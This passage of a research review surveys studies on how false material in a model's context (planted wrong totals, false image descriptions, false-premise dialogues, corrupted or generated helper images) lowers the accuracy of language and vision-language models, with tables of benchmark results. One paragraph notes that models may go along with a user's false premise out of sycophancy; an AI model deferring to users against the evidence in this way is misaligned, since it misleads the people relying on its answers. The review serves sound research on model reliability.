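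Prompting models to recheck their last total at every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary before continuing, gave mixed results. Gemma3 models that wrote out a chain of thought did better in the early turns, but the rechecking filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

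The Qwen3 thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have treated each turn independently because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier totals, which would explain why wrong totals did no harm.

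Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not stop them from self-conditioning, even when the researchers generated flawed reasoning to match the planted totals. However, those histories kept the old reasoning, so comparing these models with ones trained to reason does not isolate the effect of training.

An error can do harm even when the context clearly labels it as an error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small text models that call software tools and become more likely to repeat a call once the context shows that it failed. The chance of repeating the call roughly doubles if the error message quotes it, so that it appears twice instead of once.

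### A counter that stays ten too high

The running-sum test does not count inherited errors, but they caused all the damage in the vial example. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured them directly. Its test gives Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model writes the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two integers and a copied token. If the code has appeared before, the model reports a duplicate instead. With no error planted, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps on each of two machines.

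At around step 100 of each run, Serval changed the count in the model's latest line to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. About a hundred correctly numbered lines preceded the altered one, yet the model kept adding one to the last value, so the error propagated without any new mistake. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Serval notes that the task itself asks the model to carry the count forward, so the result shows that a wrong value persists but doesn't identify the mechanism.

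The count also went wrong when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. This happened in all 20 runs on both machines, but Serval detected no clear effect on the codes and sums. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Nobody had planted these errors, and they tended to persist as the planted ones did, which is some evidence that planted errors are representative here.

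Even useful text caused errors elsewhere in the task. A list of the codes already seen cut errors in spotting duplicates to about a quarter on one machine, but the counter failed in all 20 runs. Systems that place retrieved notes before each message do something similar, so a note that helps with one part of a task may disrupt another.

Serval's last experiment tested whether a reminder could protect the counter from this disruption. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. With an exact reminder before each message, it went wrong in none. With neutral text of the same length, it went wrong in 19, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs with an error, only eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

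The reminders came from a program that always had the true count. A deployed system would need an equally reliable source, and for a reading from a picture, that source is normally the picture itself. Serval ran the altered-count, inserted-text and reminder experiments on only one small model and one artificial task. Thinking might well change the outcome, as it did for the running sum.

A planted error can also become harder to find as later steps rework it. *The Hallucination Snowball* follows 346 errors planted at the start of a text pipeline in which four agents produce a financial analysis. A wrong figure becomes a calculation, then prose, then an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth.

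### False descriptions of a picture

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to images, starting with errors that models had made themselves. GPT-4V and two open models described pictures, and whenever a description contained a false detail, the researchers asked a question about it. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without first describing the picture. After the faulty description, more than 59% of the answers to these questions agreed with the false detail.

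For their main test, called MMHalSnowball, ChatGPT wrote the false descriptions, which allowed the researchers to put the same 4,973 questions to every model. The model receives the picture, a false description presented as its own earlier reply, and a question that the picture answers. The researchers also ran controls for the length of the conversation. The results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, are typical of the open models:

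| What comes before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.24% |
| An unrelated exchange | 65.35% |
| An accurate description | 89.28% |
| A false description | 14.96% |

An extra exchange lowered the model's score by about 6 points, and a false one lowered it by 56. The model relied on the text where it seemed to contain the answer, which is why the accurate description helped and the false one hurt. GPT-4V's score fell only from 60.49% to 52.00%, and it sometimes corrected the false detail. All these models are now old, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their main test simulates errors instead of collecting each model's own.

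They also tried to make the models rely more on the picture. Their method, Residual Visual Decoding, computes the score of each possible next token twice, once with the dialogue history and once without it, and mixes the two:

$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{score}(\text{image, history, question}) + \alpha\,\text{score}(\text{image, question})$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises when the image makes a large difference to the prediction. This weighting raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 14.96% to 32.84%, still less than half of its accuracy without the false description. Just telling the model to answer "based on the given image" lowered accuracy slightly, to 13.41%.

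### Six-turn dialogues with a false premise

Two exchanges are too few to show whether errors build up. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, constructed 4,992 dialogues of six turns each. For each picture, a language model breaks a caption into simple facts, and the procedure then alters some of them, so that a cheetah becomes a leopard or a red object becomes orange. The questions follow a fixed plan:

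1. The user asks about something basic, such as what an object is or how many there are.
2. The user asks about finer attributes and positions.
3. The user asks a question that takes a false fact for granted, for instance why an object that is not in the picture is running.
4. The user refers to the false fact indirectly, with a word such as "it" or "they".
5. The user asks for an inference or comparison based on the false fact.
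6. The user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

In turns 3 to 5, the model can answer correctly only if it does not accept the false premise. GPT-5 marks each answer against a reference answer, and its marks had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. Jiang and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 of the dialogues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each turn.

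| Model | Type | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 51.30 | 26.95 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Open | 43.10 | 21.50 | 14.70 | 5.90 | 6.55 | 49.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 61.65 | 34.00 | 51.45 | 13.85 | 5.05 | 72.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
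| GLM-4.6V-106B | Open | 68.25 | 42.20 | 32.60 | 23.30 | 10.35 | 75.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Proprietary | 55.75 | 36.50 | 43.05 | 24.55 | 17.55 | 72.15 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Seed-1.6 | Proprietary | 65.60 | 37.80 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

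Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 score within a few points of each other at turn 1, but by turn 5 Qwen3-VL-8B has dropped to 5.05% while Kimi K2.5 has returned to its starting score. GPT-5's score falls moderately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does almost as badly as the open Qwen models. How well a model reads a picture in a single turn evidently does not predict how well it resists a false premise.

Kimi K2.5's average stayed steady, but it answered all three questions from turns 3 to 5 correctly in only 36.95% of dialogues. Seed-1.6 did so in 41.70% and GPT-5 in 23.25%, and none of the other eight models reached 5%.

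### Does the dialogue suppress the picture?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the recovery at turn 6 that the models still have the visual evidence and that the accumulating text only suppresses it. The results support the first claim, because Qwen3-VL-8B answers 72.05% of the last questions correctly after three turns built on a falsehood, which would be hard without access to the picture. The claim about suppression is much less secure, because the questions differ across the six turns and changes in accuracy may reflect changes in difficulty.

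The scores at turn 6 strongly suggest this. Nine of the eleven models score higher there than at turn 1, before the dialogue could suppress anything. Between turns 5 and 6, Kimi K2.5 gains 11 points and Seed-1.6 gains 16, although neither had fallen much by turn 5. Probably either the questions at turn 6 are easier or the request to look closely helps regardless of the history. In either case, the jump from 5.05% to 72.05% overstates how much suppressed evidence the request brought back.

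Accuracy also falls at turn 2, before the explicit false premise. The drop is between 19 and 30 points for every model, including those that later resist the premise well. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to interference from the short history. A simpler explanation is that fine attributes and positions are harder to read than the identity of an object, and this would affect strong and weak models alike. (The appendix does mention some misleading premises in the first two turns, which makes the drop harder still to interpret.)

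The falsehood also comes from the user rather than from the model's own error. A model that goes along with "Why is the leopard running?" may be deferring to the person who asked. This tendency, called sycophancy, could produce the same low scores without any conversation history. Even Turn 5 states or implies the false fact again, so the model does not have to rely on anything it said earlier.

Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the test fills the history with the model's own answers or with scripted ones, though the data include a correct and a false scripted answer for every question. False scripted answers would have given all eleven models the same planted errors. But if the history held each model's own answers, a model that rejected the premise at turn 3 would have entered turn 4 with fewer errors in its history, and this would explain part of the gap between Kimi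 K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the position of the false premise mattered. They removed turn 1 or turn 2 at random, and the same pattern appeared one turn earlier. However, the later questions also moved one turn earlier, so the same shift would appear if the questions themselves caused the pattern. A more decisive test would be to ask the turn 5 question with no history, and the turn 1 question again at turn 5. Zhong and colleagues kept the question fixed, and their results show that false text in the history can override a picture the model would otherwise read correctly.

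Some evidence for suppression comes from systems of several visual agents. *Visual Multi-Agent System* reports that one agent's false statement grows in later agents' work as attention to the image declines, because the agents pass on visual information mainly as text. This supports suppression as a mechanism but does not establish how much of the fall in the six-turn dialogues it explains.

The remedy that Jiang and colleagues based on their interpretation improves accuracy very little. Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification feeds visual information back into the model's middle layers when the model is uncertain, and it also mixes in predictions made without the history, as Residual Visual Decoding does. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raises accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%, or from 63 to 70 correct answers in 2,000 dialogues. At turn 6 the gain is about one point. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy at turn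 5 rises from 0.50% to 0.65%. The method outperforms the six alternatives at turn 5 on both models, but none of the methods reduces the collapse much.

Residual Visual Decoding, one of those alternatives, had more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description, but in the six-turn dialogues it leaves the same model at 0.50% at turn 5. It probably fails there because it removes the history from half of the calculation but keeps the current question, which contains the false premise at turn 5. If the history were the main problem, removing it should have helped more.

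### Where the text and image results agree

False material in the history harms later answers beyond any effect of length, both in the running sum and in questions about pictures. This is the best-supported finding of the planted-error work because both experiments had a comparison that separates the two effects, a corrected history for the running sum and an unrelated exchange for the picture questions. Larger models do little better in either setting. After a false description, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 14.74% and the 7-billion version 14.96%. Among the newer models in the six-turn test, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 9.35% at turn 5 and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 5.05%.

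The results on reasoning training agree less closely. Reasoning training removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, at least for the Qwen3 models, but the six-turn dialogues do not show whether it does the same for images. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 can reason before they answer, but so can Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell to 10.60%. Jiang and colleagues do not report which thinking settings they used.

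*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) directly compared ordinary and thinking versions of models and found that reasoning training made the problem worse. The researchers kept the model's own reasoning but swapped the picture, so that statements true of the first picture became false of the second. This avoids doubt about whether planted text resembles a model's own, although a picture doesn't normally change while a model is answering. The model then continued from a prompt to "check the figure again", usually as if the first picture were still there. Accuracy fell by 17.9% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 48.3% for the thinking version. For ERNIE-4.5-VL, it fell by 34.3% and 60.3%. The largest Qwen3-VL thinking model, with 235 billion parameters, lost more accuracy than the one with 8 billion.

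Observations of ordinary runs partly conflict with these results. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as non-thinking models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step work, including one made of visual puzzles. On MathVista and MMMU, two other benchmarks with images, both kinds recovered at similar rates, and the thinking models did better because they failed less often to begin with.

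The location of the error may explain much of the disagreement. In the running-sum experiment, the planted errors were in finished turns, the earlier reasoning was gone, and the model could start each turn afresh from exact text. In the picture-swapping test, the false statements were part of the reasoning still in progress. Thinking may protect a model from errors in its old answers but make it rely more on its current reasoning. A good test would vary the share of wrong answers in a multimodal thinking model's history while keeping the picture unchanged.

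## Experiments with images a model draws for itself

A false sentence in the dialogue history can override a picture that the model would otherwise read correctly. When a model draws a helper image for itself, the false evidence can be a picture instead. Helper images are meant to reveal a relation that was hard to see, like the extra line a student adds to a geometry diagram. Five studies from 2026 measured how these images affect the model's answers.

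### Copied, edited and generated pixels

The simplest helper image is a crop or a marked copy of the original. Enlarging a crop can blur it but adds no objects, because the program computes each new pixel from its neighbours. A box, highlight or grid covers some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. A crop or box therefore shows the real scene even when it is misplaced.

A system can also give an outside editing tool an operation and a location, such as highlighting one branch of a circuit, and get back the altered image. Ordinary drawing code changes only the pixels that the instruction covers, but an image-editing model generates the whole image again and can introduce errors in the parts that should stay the same.

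A generator draws every pixel anew, but most generators in these experiments start from the original picture, so the boundary with editing is not sharp. Stable Diffusion 3.5, one of the generators Yu and colleagues used, adds noise to the original and then removes it in 28 steps, guided by the written request. The result is plausible given the request and the rough layout of the original. Plausible pictures have ordinary details, but questions are often about an unusual one, which may be why the blue stool in the earlier example turned white. Resolution is also a limit. Janus-Pro-7B, a unified model in the same study, draws helper images of 384 by 384 pixels, a tenth of the width of a photograph 3,840 pixels wide.

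In the vial example, a crop of the label would show a faint decimal point or none. A generator given the request "make the label clearer" could draw a crisp "25 mg/mL", which would be wrong and easier to read than the real label.

### Thirteen pairs of models on ten tasks

Yu and colleagues, at Princeton University and Meta, compared each model's answers with and without a generated helper image on ten tasks covering charts, visual search, puzzles, spatial relations and mathematics. They paired each of three open models that read images (two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and GLM-4.6V Flash) with four image generators, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana, for a total of 13 pairs. They call the model's written request for a helper image the "hint".

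The helper lowered accuracy in 106 of the 130 comparisons, by 3.7 percentage points on average. Every pair lost accuracy on at least six of the ten tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy without a helper on eight tasks. With a helper, it lost the most accuracy, 6.9 points on average, and did not improve on any task. The two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, each lost accuracy on eight tasks.

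The largest losses by far were on VSTAR, a benchmark about small objects in high-resolution photographs, where the average loss was 21.0 points and the worst pair lost 31.3. One spatial task gained about 13 points. The average loss over the other eight tasks was still about 3.6 points, so neither extreme accounts for the overall result.

Longer reasoning did not remove the loss from a generated helper. When Qwen3-VL 8B used its thinking mode, the loss grew from 2.1 to 5.4 points on charts and from 1.5 to 7.9 on ERQA, a benchmark of robotics questions, but shrank from 3.9 to 2.9 on the mathematics benchmark MathVista.

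The researchers labelled 10 to 20 wrong answers per sampled benchmark by the step that had gone wrong. The hint was bad in 66% of cases, the image was faulty in 28%, and the model made its error in the final inference in 6%. A typical bad hint was a generic request to zoom in that missed the part of the picture the question was about. Faulty images accounted for 50% to 90% of failures on charts and visual search, because the generator lost fine details that the hint had correctly identified. On spatial, puzzle and mathematics tasks, bad hints accounted for 70% to 100% of failures.

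These shares describe only wrong answers, many of which would probably have been wrong without a helper. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, gets only about a quarter of the questions right on one of the logic benchmarks when it answers directly. A bad helper is therefore not always the cause of a wrong answer. Models also sometimes answered correctly with a visibly flawed helper.

### The cost of the drawing itself

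A model that answers directly uses neither the hint nor the image, so the main comparison does not show which of them causes the harm. Yu and colleagues separated the two with a matched control, in which Qwen3-VL 8B received the same original, hint and final instruction each time and only the attached image changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attached to the hint | VSTAR (191 questions) | RoboSpatial-Compatibility (105 questions) | ChartQAPro (1,425 questions) |
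|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.21 | 59.05 | 39.86 |
| A second copy of the original | 58.64 | 52.38 | 39.79 |
| A generated helper | 49.74 | 60.95 | 39.79 |

On VSTAR, adding the generated helper image turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and corrected eight, a net loss of 20 answers that lowered accuracy by 10.47 points (95% confidence interval 4.71 to 16.75). Adding a second copy of the original image instead lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points, so the presence of an extra image explains little of the loss. On the chart questions, the helper image introduced 28 errors and corrected 27. At least with this pair of models, there is therefore good evidence that the drawing itself causes harm on small details in photographs, but no evidence that it does on charts.

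The hint may reduce accuracy more than the drawing does. In the main experiment, the same model scored 81.6% on VSTAR when it answered directly, about 21 points higher than in the control with the hint alone. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the control used different answer settings, but a gap this large suggests that a poor plan can mislead a model even without a drawing.

Instructing the model to request helper images that preserved all relevant objects, text and numbers made little difference. With this instruction, accuracy on VSTAR was 62.83% without a helper image and 52.88% with one.

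Cropping the original image avoided the loss. In 43 VSTAR questions, the hint called for a crop or zoom. Qwen3-VL 8B chose the region, and a program cut it out of the original and enlarged it. Accuracy was 72.09% with the crop and 51.16% with an image generated from the same request, a difference of 20.93 points. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.65 to 37.21 points.

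The model answered 31 questions correctly with the crop, 30 with the hint alone and 22 with the generated image. Almost all of the crop's advantage over the generated image therefore came from the generated image lowering the score. On 21 spatial questions, both kinds of image lowered the score, from 14 correct answers with the hint alone to 11 with a generated image and 10 with a crop. The crop probably did harm here because it cut away surroundings that the question depended on.

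The researchers tested whether errors build up when each drawing starts from the last one, and found that nearly all the loss in accuracy came with the first drawing. They edited a helper up to ten times and, after each of several rounds, had the model answer afresh from the original picture and the latest helper. Accuracy on the chart questions was 39.16% with no helper, 37.61% after one edit and 37.40% after ten. On MathVista, the corresponding figures were 67.70%, 65.90% and 66.30%.

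Accuracy on ERQA even rose from 42.50% to 45.50% after ten edits, but that is only 12 more correct answers out of 400, and the score moved up and down as edits accumulated. The set-up probably limited the damage, since the original image stayed in the context and the model never built on its earlier answers. A system that keeps its earlier conclusions as well as its earlier drawings might do worse.

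### The task where drawing seemed to help

RoboSpatial-Compatibility tests whether a model can judge if an object would fit in a given place. Helpers raised accuracy on it in 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points, and left it unchanged in the other. On questions from the same benchmark about where things already are, accuracy fell in 12 pairs. Yu and colleagues sensibly suggest that helpers improve accuracy on the compatibility questions because these are hypothetical, and a picture with the object drawn in place shows the scene in question. For most other tasks, the photograph already contains the answer, so a generator can only copy or distort it.

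The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the consistent gains suggest. In the matched control, the helper added only 1.90 points, with a confidence interval from −5.71 to 8.57, although the same two models had gained 8.9 points in the main experiment. The gains also hardly depended on which model drew the image. Four quite different generators raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B by 20.0 to 23.8 points. A wider spread would be likely if drawing quality mattered.

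Qwen3-VL 4B started at 45.7%, roughly what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. A second image might make a model more likely to answer yes or more likely to answer no, and either shift could raise the score regardless of what the image showed. A further control with an unrelated image would help test for this.

### Images that matter without helping

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, examined outside editing and measured separately whether helper images are useful and whether models depend on them. Their 1,200 problems range from geometry diagrams to photographs of robots. They removed any problem that a model could usually solve from a written caption, so that the rest would require the picture. Each of four models attempted every problem in four settings:

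- **Text only:** the model reasons in writing from the original picture.
- **Proposed:** the model also requests visual actions, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, but nobody carries them out.
- **Carried out:** an image editor performs each action and returns the picture.
- **Corrupted:** the editor returns a natural-looking picture in which it has altered something relevant to the question, and the model does not know this.

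| Model | Text only | Proposed | Carried out | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Three of the four models did worse with the edited pictures than with text alone, and the fourth, o3, gained only 0.3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best when it planned visual actions that were not carried out, so some of the benefit of drawing may come from deciding what to look at.

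Another model, GPT-5.4, picked the most important visual step in each attempt and scored, from 0 to 1, how relevant the requested action was and how faithfully the returned picture matched the request. Across the four models, relevance averaged 0.96 to 0.99, but faithfulness averaged only 0.59 to 0.63. Human reviewers found 70.2% of the faithfulness scores fully reasonable and 92.9% at least partly reasonable, so the values are approximate, but scoring errors could not easily explain such a wide gap.

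Yan and colleagues report high relevance scores, while Yu and colleagues found that most labelled failures began with a bad hint, probably because they applied different standards. Yan and colleagues credit a request for targeting relevant evidence, even if it does not lead to the answer, and relevance was above 0.9 in failed attempts too. Yu and colleagues looked only at failures and counted a hint as bad if it missed the information needed. A request to enlarge a chart's legend could meet the first standard and fail the second. Yu and colleagues also used mostly smaller models.

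More faithful pictures mainly did less harm. Yan and colleagues compared the proposed and carried-out settings problem by problem. When the returned picture was completely unfaithful, the models lost a net 6.1 points on flat diagrams and 9.3 points on three-dimensional scenes. When it was fully faithful, they lost a net 1.2 points on the diagrams and gained a net 0.3 on the scenes.

Corrupting the pictures changed from 32.7% of answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 54.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Accuracy fell far less. GPT-5.5, for example, changed 624 of its 1,200 answers but got only 28 fewer right. Roughly half its answers were already wrong before the corruption, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Some answers would also change if the model attempted the problem again. The study gives no rate for this, so the percentages are upper limits on how often the corruption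 itself changed the answer.

The altered pictures also varied in quality. People who inspected 120 of them found 68 with no outright failure on any of five criteria. On those 68, accuracy fell from 42.65% to 33.82%, a larger drop than in the full set. Accuracy fell most clearly in the three-dimensional scenes, by an average of 13.6 points across the four models. In one of these problems, altered markers changed o3's count of objects from two to five.

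A model can depend on an image that does not help it because the two depend on different comparisons. Suppose that the answer follows the helper on a share $d$ of questions and the original on the rest. Let $o$ be the accuracy of answers that follow the original, and $h$ the accuracy of those that follow the helper. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,o + d\,h$$

The gain over having no helper is $d(h-o)$. If a correct helper only repeats what the original already shows, $h$ equals $o$ and the gain is zero, however often the model relies on it. If corruption then lowers $h$ to $h'$, the model loses $d(h-h')$. For example, with $d = 0.5$, $o = h = 0.6$ and $h' = 0.3$, the model loses 15 points to a corrupted helper that would have added nothing even if it were correct.

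GPT-5.5 came close to this pattern on the three-dimensional scenes, scoring 52.5% with text only, 52.5% with edited pictures and 47.5% with corrupted ones. Evidence that a model uses its helper images therefore doesn't show that they improve its answers, and a bad image does more harm when the model relies on it heavily.

### From noise to misleading pictures to useful ones

In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested how good a drawing has to be before it helps a model. They used VGAU-Diag, a set of six kinds of puzzle, including mazes, box-pushing and sliding blocks. For most of them, the model has to give a complete list of moves, which a program checks, so guessing rarely succeeds. The helper image is usually a copy of the puzzle with a grid and coordinates drawn over it.

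The researchers gave helper images of different quality to models of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of easy mazes that four of the models solved.

| Helper image | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 1.6 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Picture from a different maze | 1.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Drawn by Qwen-Image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 38.3 |
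| Drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.3 | 26.6 | 31.6 | 58.3 |
| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 8.3 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Correct grid supplied by the researchers | 40.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zhu and colleagues describe three stages, which are levels of image quality rather than steps in time. Noise interferes, plausible but wrong pictures mislead, and accurate pictures assist. For Qwen3.6-Plus, noise lowered the score by 10 points, a picture from a different maze lowered it by 55, and a correct grid raised it by 30. Noise gives the model nothing to reason from, but a picture of the wrong maze gives it a consistent set of walls and paths. A route through them can be valid for that maze without solving the one in the question.

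Improving a very poor generator may therefore lower the whole system's accuracy before raising it. How far the generator has to improve depends on the model that reads its drawings. Drawings by Nano Banana 2 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 20 points but left the 27-billion-parameter model slightly below its score without a helper.

The study also found a flaw in a common test procedure, in which the model makes one move, draws the new state of the puzzle, and continues from the drawing. The number of rounds matched the number of moves in the shortest correct solution, so the model did not have to work out when to stop. Show-o2, an open unified model, solved 56.6% of the easy parking puzzles this way, but none when it had to decide how many moves remained. Another model, LLaDA2.0-Uni, fell from 40.0% to zero. The original procedure still produced unexpectedly high scores when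 the researchers replaced the drawings with noise, so at least some of the apparent benefit did not come from the images.

### Why correct pictures can go unused

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are usually limited more by how well they understand a helper image than by how well they draw one. They compared the grids that eight open unified models drew with correct grids, on all six kinds of puzzle. The correct grid gave a better result in only 12 of the 48 comparisons. This seems to contradict the Princeton and Meta labels, in which the final inference was at fault in only 6% of failures.

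Part of the difference arises because the methods detect different failures. Labeling the step that went wrong tends to identify the earliest fault, so when the hint is bad, the label doesn't show whether the model could have used a good picture. Supplying a correct grid removes bad hints and bad drawings, so any remaining failure must come from reading the picture or planning the moves. If a system rarely produces a correct image, inference failures can make up a small share of its errors even if it uses correct images poorly.

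The models also differ, since the labelled failures came from Qwen3-VL and Gemini, while the 48 comparisons involved open unified models that solved hardly any of the puzzles. Both scores were zero in many of those comparisons. This shows that a correct grid was not enough, but it is weak evidence about which weakness matters most in a system that can do the task. Better pictures often helped when a unified model had some ability. Drawing was also a serious obstacle for LongCat-Next, which solved 20% of easy mazes with its own grid and 60% with a correct one, and went from 5% to 60% on easy tile-matching puzzles.

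Results for Qwen3-VL 8B suggest that the tasks may matter even more. When Yu and colleagues gave it correct reference images for mazes, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 49.8%. In VGAU-Diag, a correct grid raised its success on easy mazes from 5% to 55%, but its success on medium and hard mazes stayed at zero. The benefit of a correct picture can thus depend on the kind of picture and the number of moves the model has to plan.

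In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) found both obstacles in stronger systems. They built five kinds of visual puzzle, such as folding paper and moving cars out of a crowded car park, at five levels of difficulty. Unified versions of Gemini that drew pictures as they reasoned often did worse than their text-only counterparts. In the car-park puzzle, the drawings added and removed cars or showed exits that did not exist, and the mistakes accumulated from one picture to the next.

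Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when the researchers replaced the picture of the car park with exact written coordinates, so a lack of planning ability does not explain the failures. But even when given correct pictures of every intermediate step, the unified models did not reliably score above chance on the planning puzzles. Such pictures helped considerably on a shape-fitting task, and they helped models that produce only text more than they helped the unified models.

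Drawing and writing also seem to be loosely connected in these systems. Even at the easiest level of the car-park puzzle, about half of all the puzzles solved were solved only in the text or only in the pictures. If the pictures had guided the text, the two would have agreed more often. (Whether visible reasoning reflects what produced an answer is a wider question that also applies to text.)

An image can also follow its plan faithfully and still not help, because the plan itself was unhelpful. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate, on a five-point scale, how well helper images carried out the intended plan. On spatial questions, images that GPT-4o had requested from OpenAI's image generator scored 4.35, but accuracy fell from 36% without images to 27% with them. On geometry questions, the images scored 4.69 and accuracy stayed at 27%. GPT-4o was rating images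 made to its own instructions, which may have inflated the scores. Even so, the result fits the labels that attribute most of the failures to the hint.

### The case for helper images

The strongest argument for helper images is that accurate ones can greatly improve a model's performance. With a correct grid, Qwen3.6-Plus solved 98% of the hard mazes in VGAU-Diag, up from none, and GPT-5.4 solved 58% of hard box-pushing puzzles, up from 2%. These models evidently could plan but could not reliably read the picture.

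Nano Banana 2 did better on the easy versions of all six puzzles when it first drew a grid for itself. Its success rate rose from 35% to 55% on mazes, from 25% to 50% on path-tracing and from 35% to 70% on tile-matching. With a correct grid, it reached 90% on path-tracing, so better drawing would help it further. The smallest gain was 5 points on box-pushing, which is one puzzle out of 20.

Wen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from 3,000 questions and more than 30 models. Seven open unified models answered the questions both directly and after making a drawing, and six were less accurate overall when they drew first. But six of the seven improved on multi-step spatial questions, by 1 to 15 points. BAGEL's score rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. Ovis-U1's score fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on the same mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on the puzzles.

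The gains on mazes and sliding puzzles may be overstated. Wen and colleagues had the models alternate between drawing and deciding for as many steps as each puzzle required. Zhu and colleagues, who cite this benchmark as one source of their step-by-step method, found that knowing the number of steps could account for most of a model's success. In their tests, BAGEL solved 13.3% of easy box-pushing puzzles when given the number of steps and none without it. Nobody has reported rerunning the original benchmark without this information. The gains on multi-step spatial questions are probably more reliable, since those questions do not ask for a list of moves of a fixed length.

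Supporters can also reply that developers have hardly trained most of these systems to draw as part of their reasoning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which carefully chosen training data made generated images useful on narrow tasks, and Zeller and colleagues expect models to need dedicated training to base decisions on their own pictures. The models in all five studies also predate the strongest systems of late 2026. Better generators should produce fewer faulty images, but they would not by themselves correct a hint that specifies the wrong thing. Qwen3-VL models that could choose whether to draw did so on only 2% to 12% of questions and stayed within 0.7 points of their accuracy without images.

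The clearest successes all used a grid with coordinates, which adds structure to a picture without requiring the generator to reproduce any fine detail. The grid also lets the model write down positions and reason about them in text, which is probably why exact written coordinates worked so well in the car-park puzzle. For a picture with a regular layout, a short program could draw the same grid over the original and leave the rest of the image untouched.

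## Errors observed in ordinary reasoning and in deployed systems

To find out what kinds of errors models make when nothing has been planted in their context, researchers collect wrong answers from ordinary runs, read the reasoning behind each one and label what went wrong.

### Misread pictures behind wrong answers

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, examined wrong answers from Vision-R1, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The answers came from two benchmarks that stress reasoning (MathVerse and LogicVista) and two that stress visual detail (MMStar and HallusionBench). GPT-5 sorted them by the type of error it found in the written reasoning. Perception errors, such as misreading a chart, made up 55.23%. Logical errors, including arithmetic mistakes and contradictory steps, made up 33.05%, and knowledge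 errors made up the remaining 12%.

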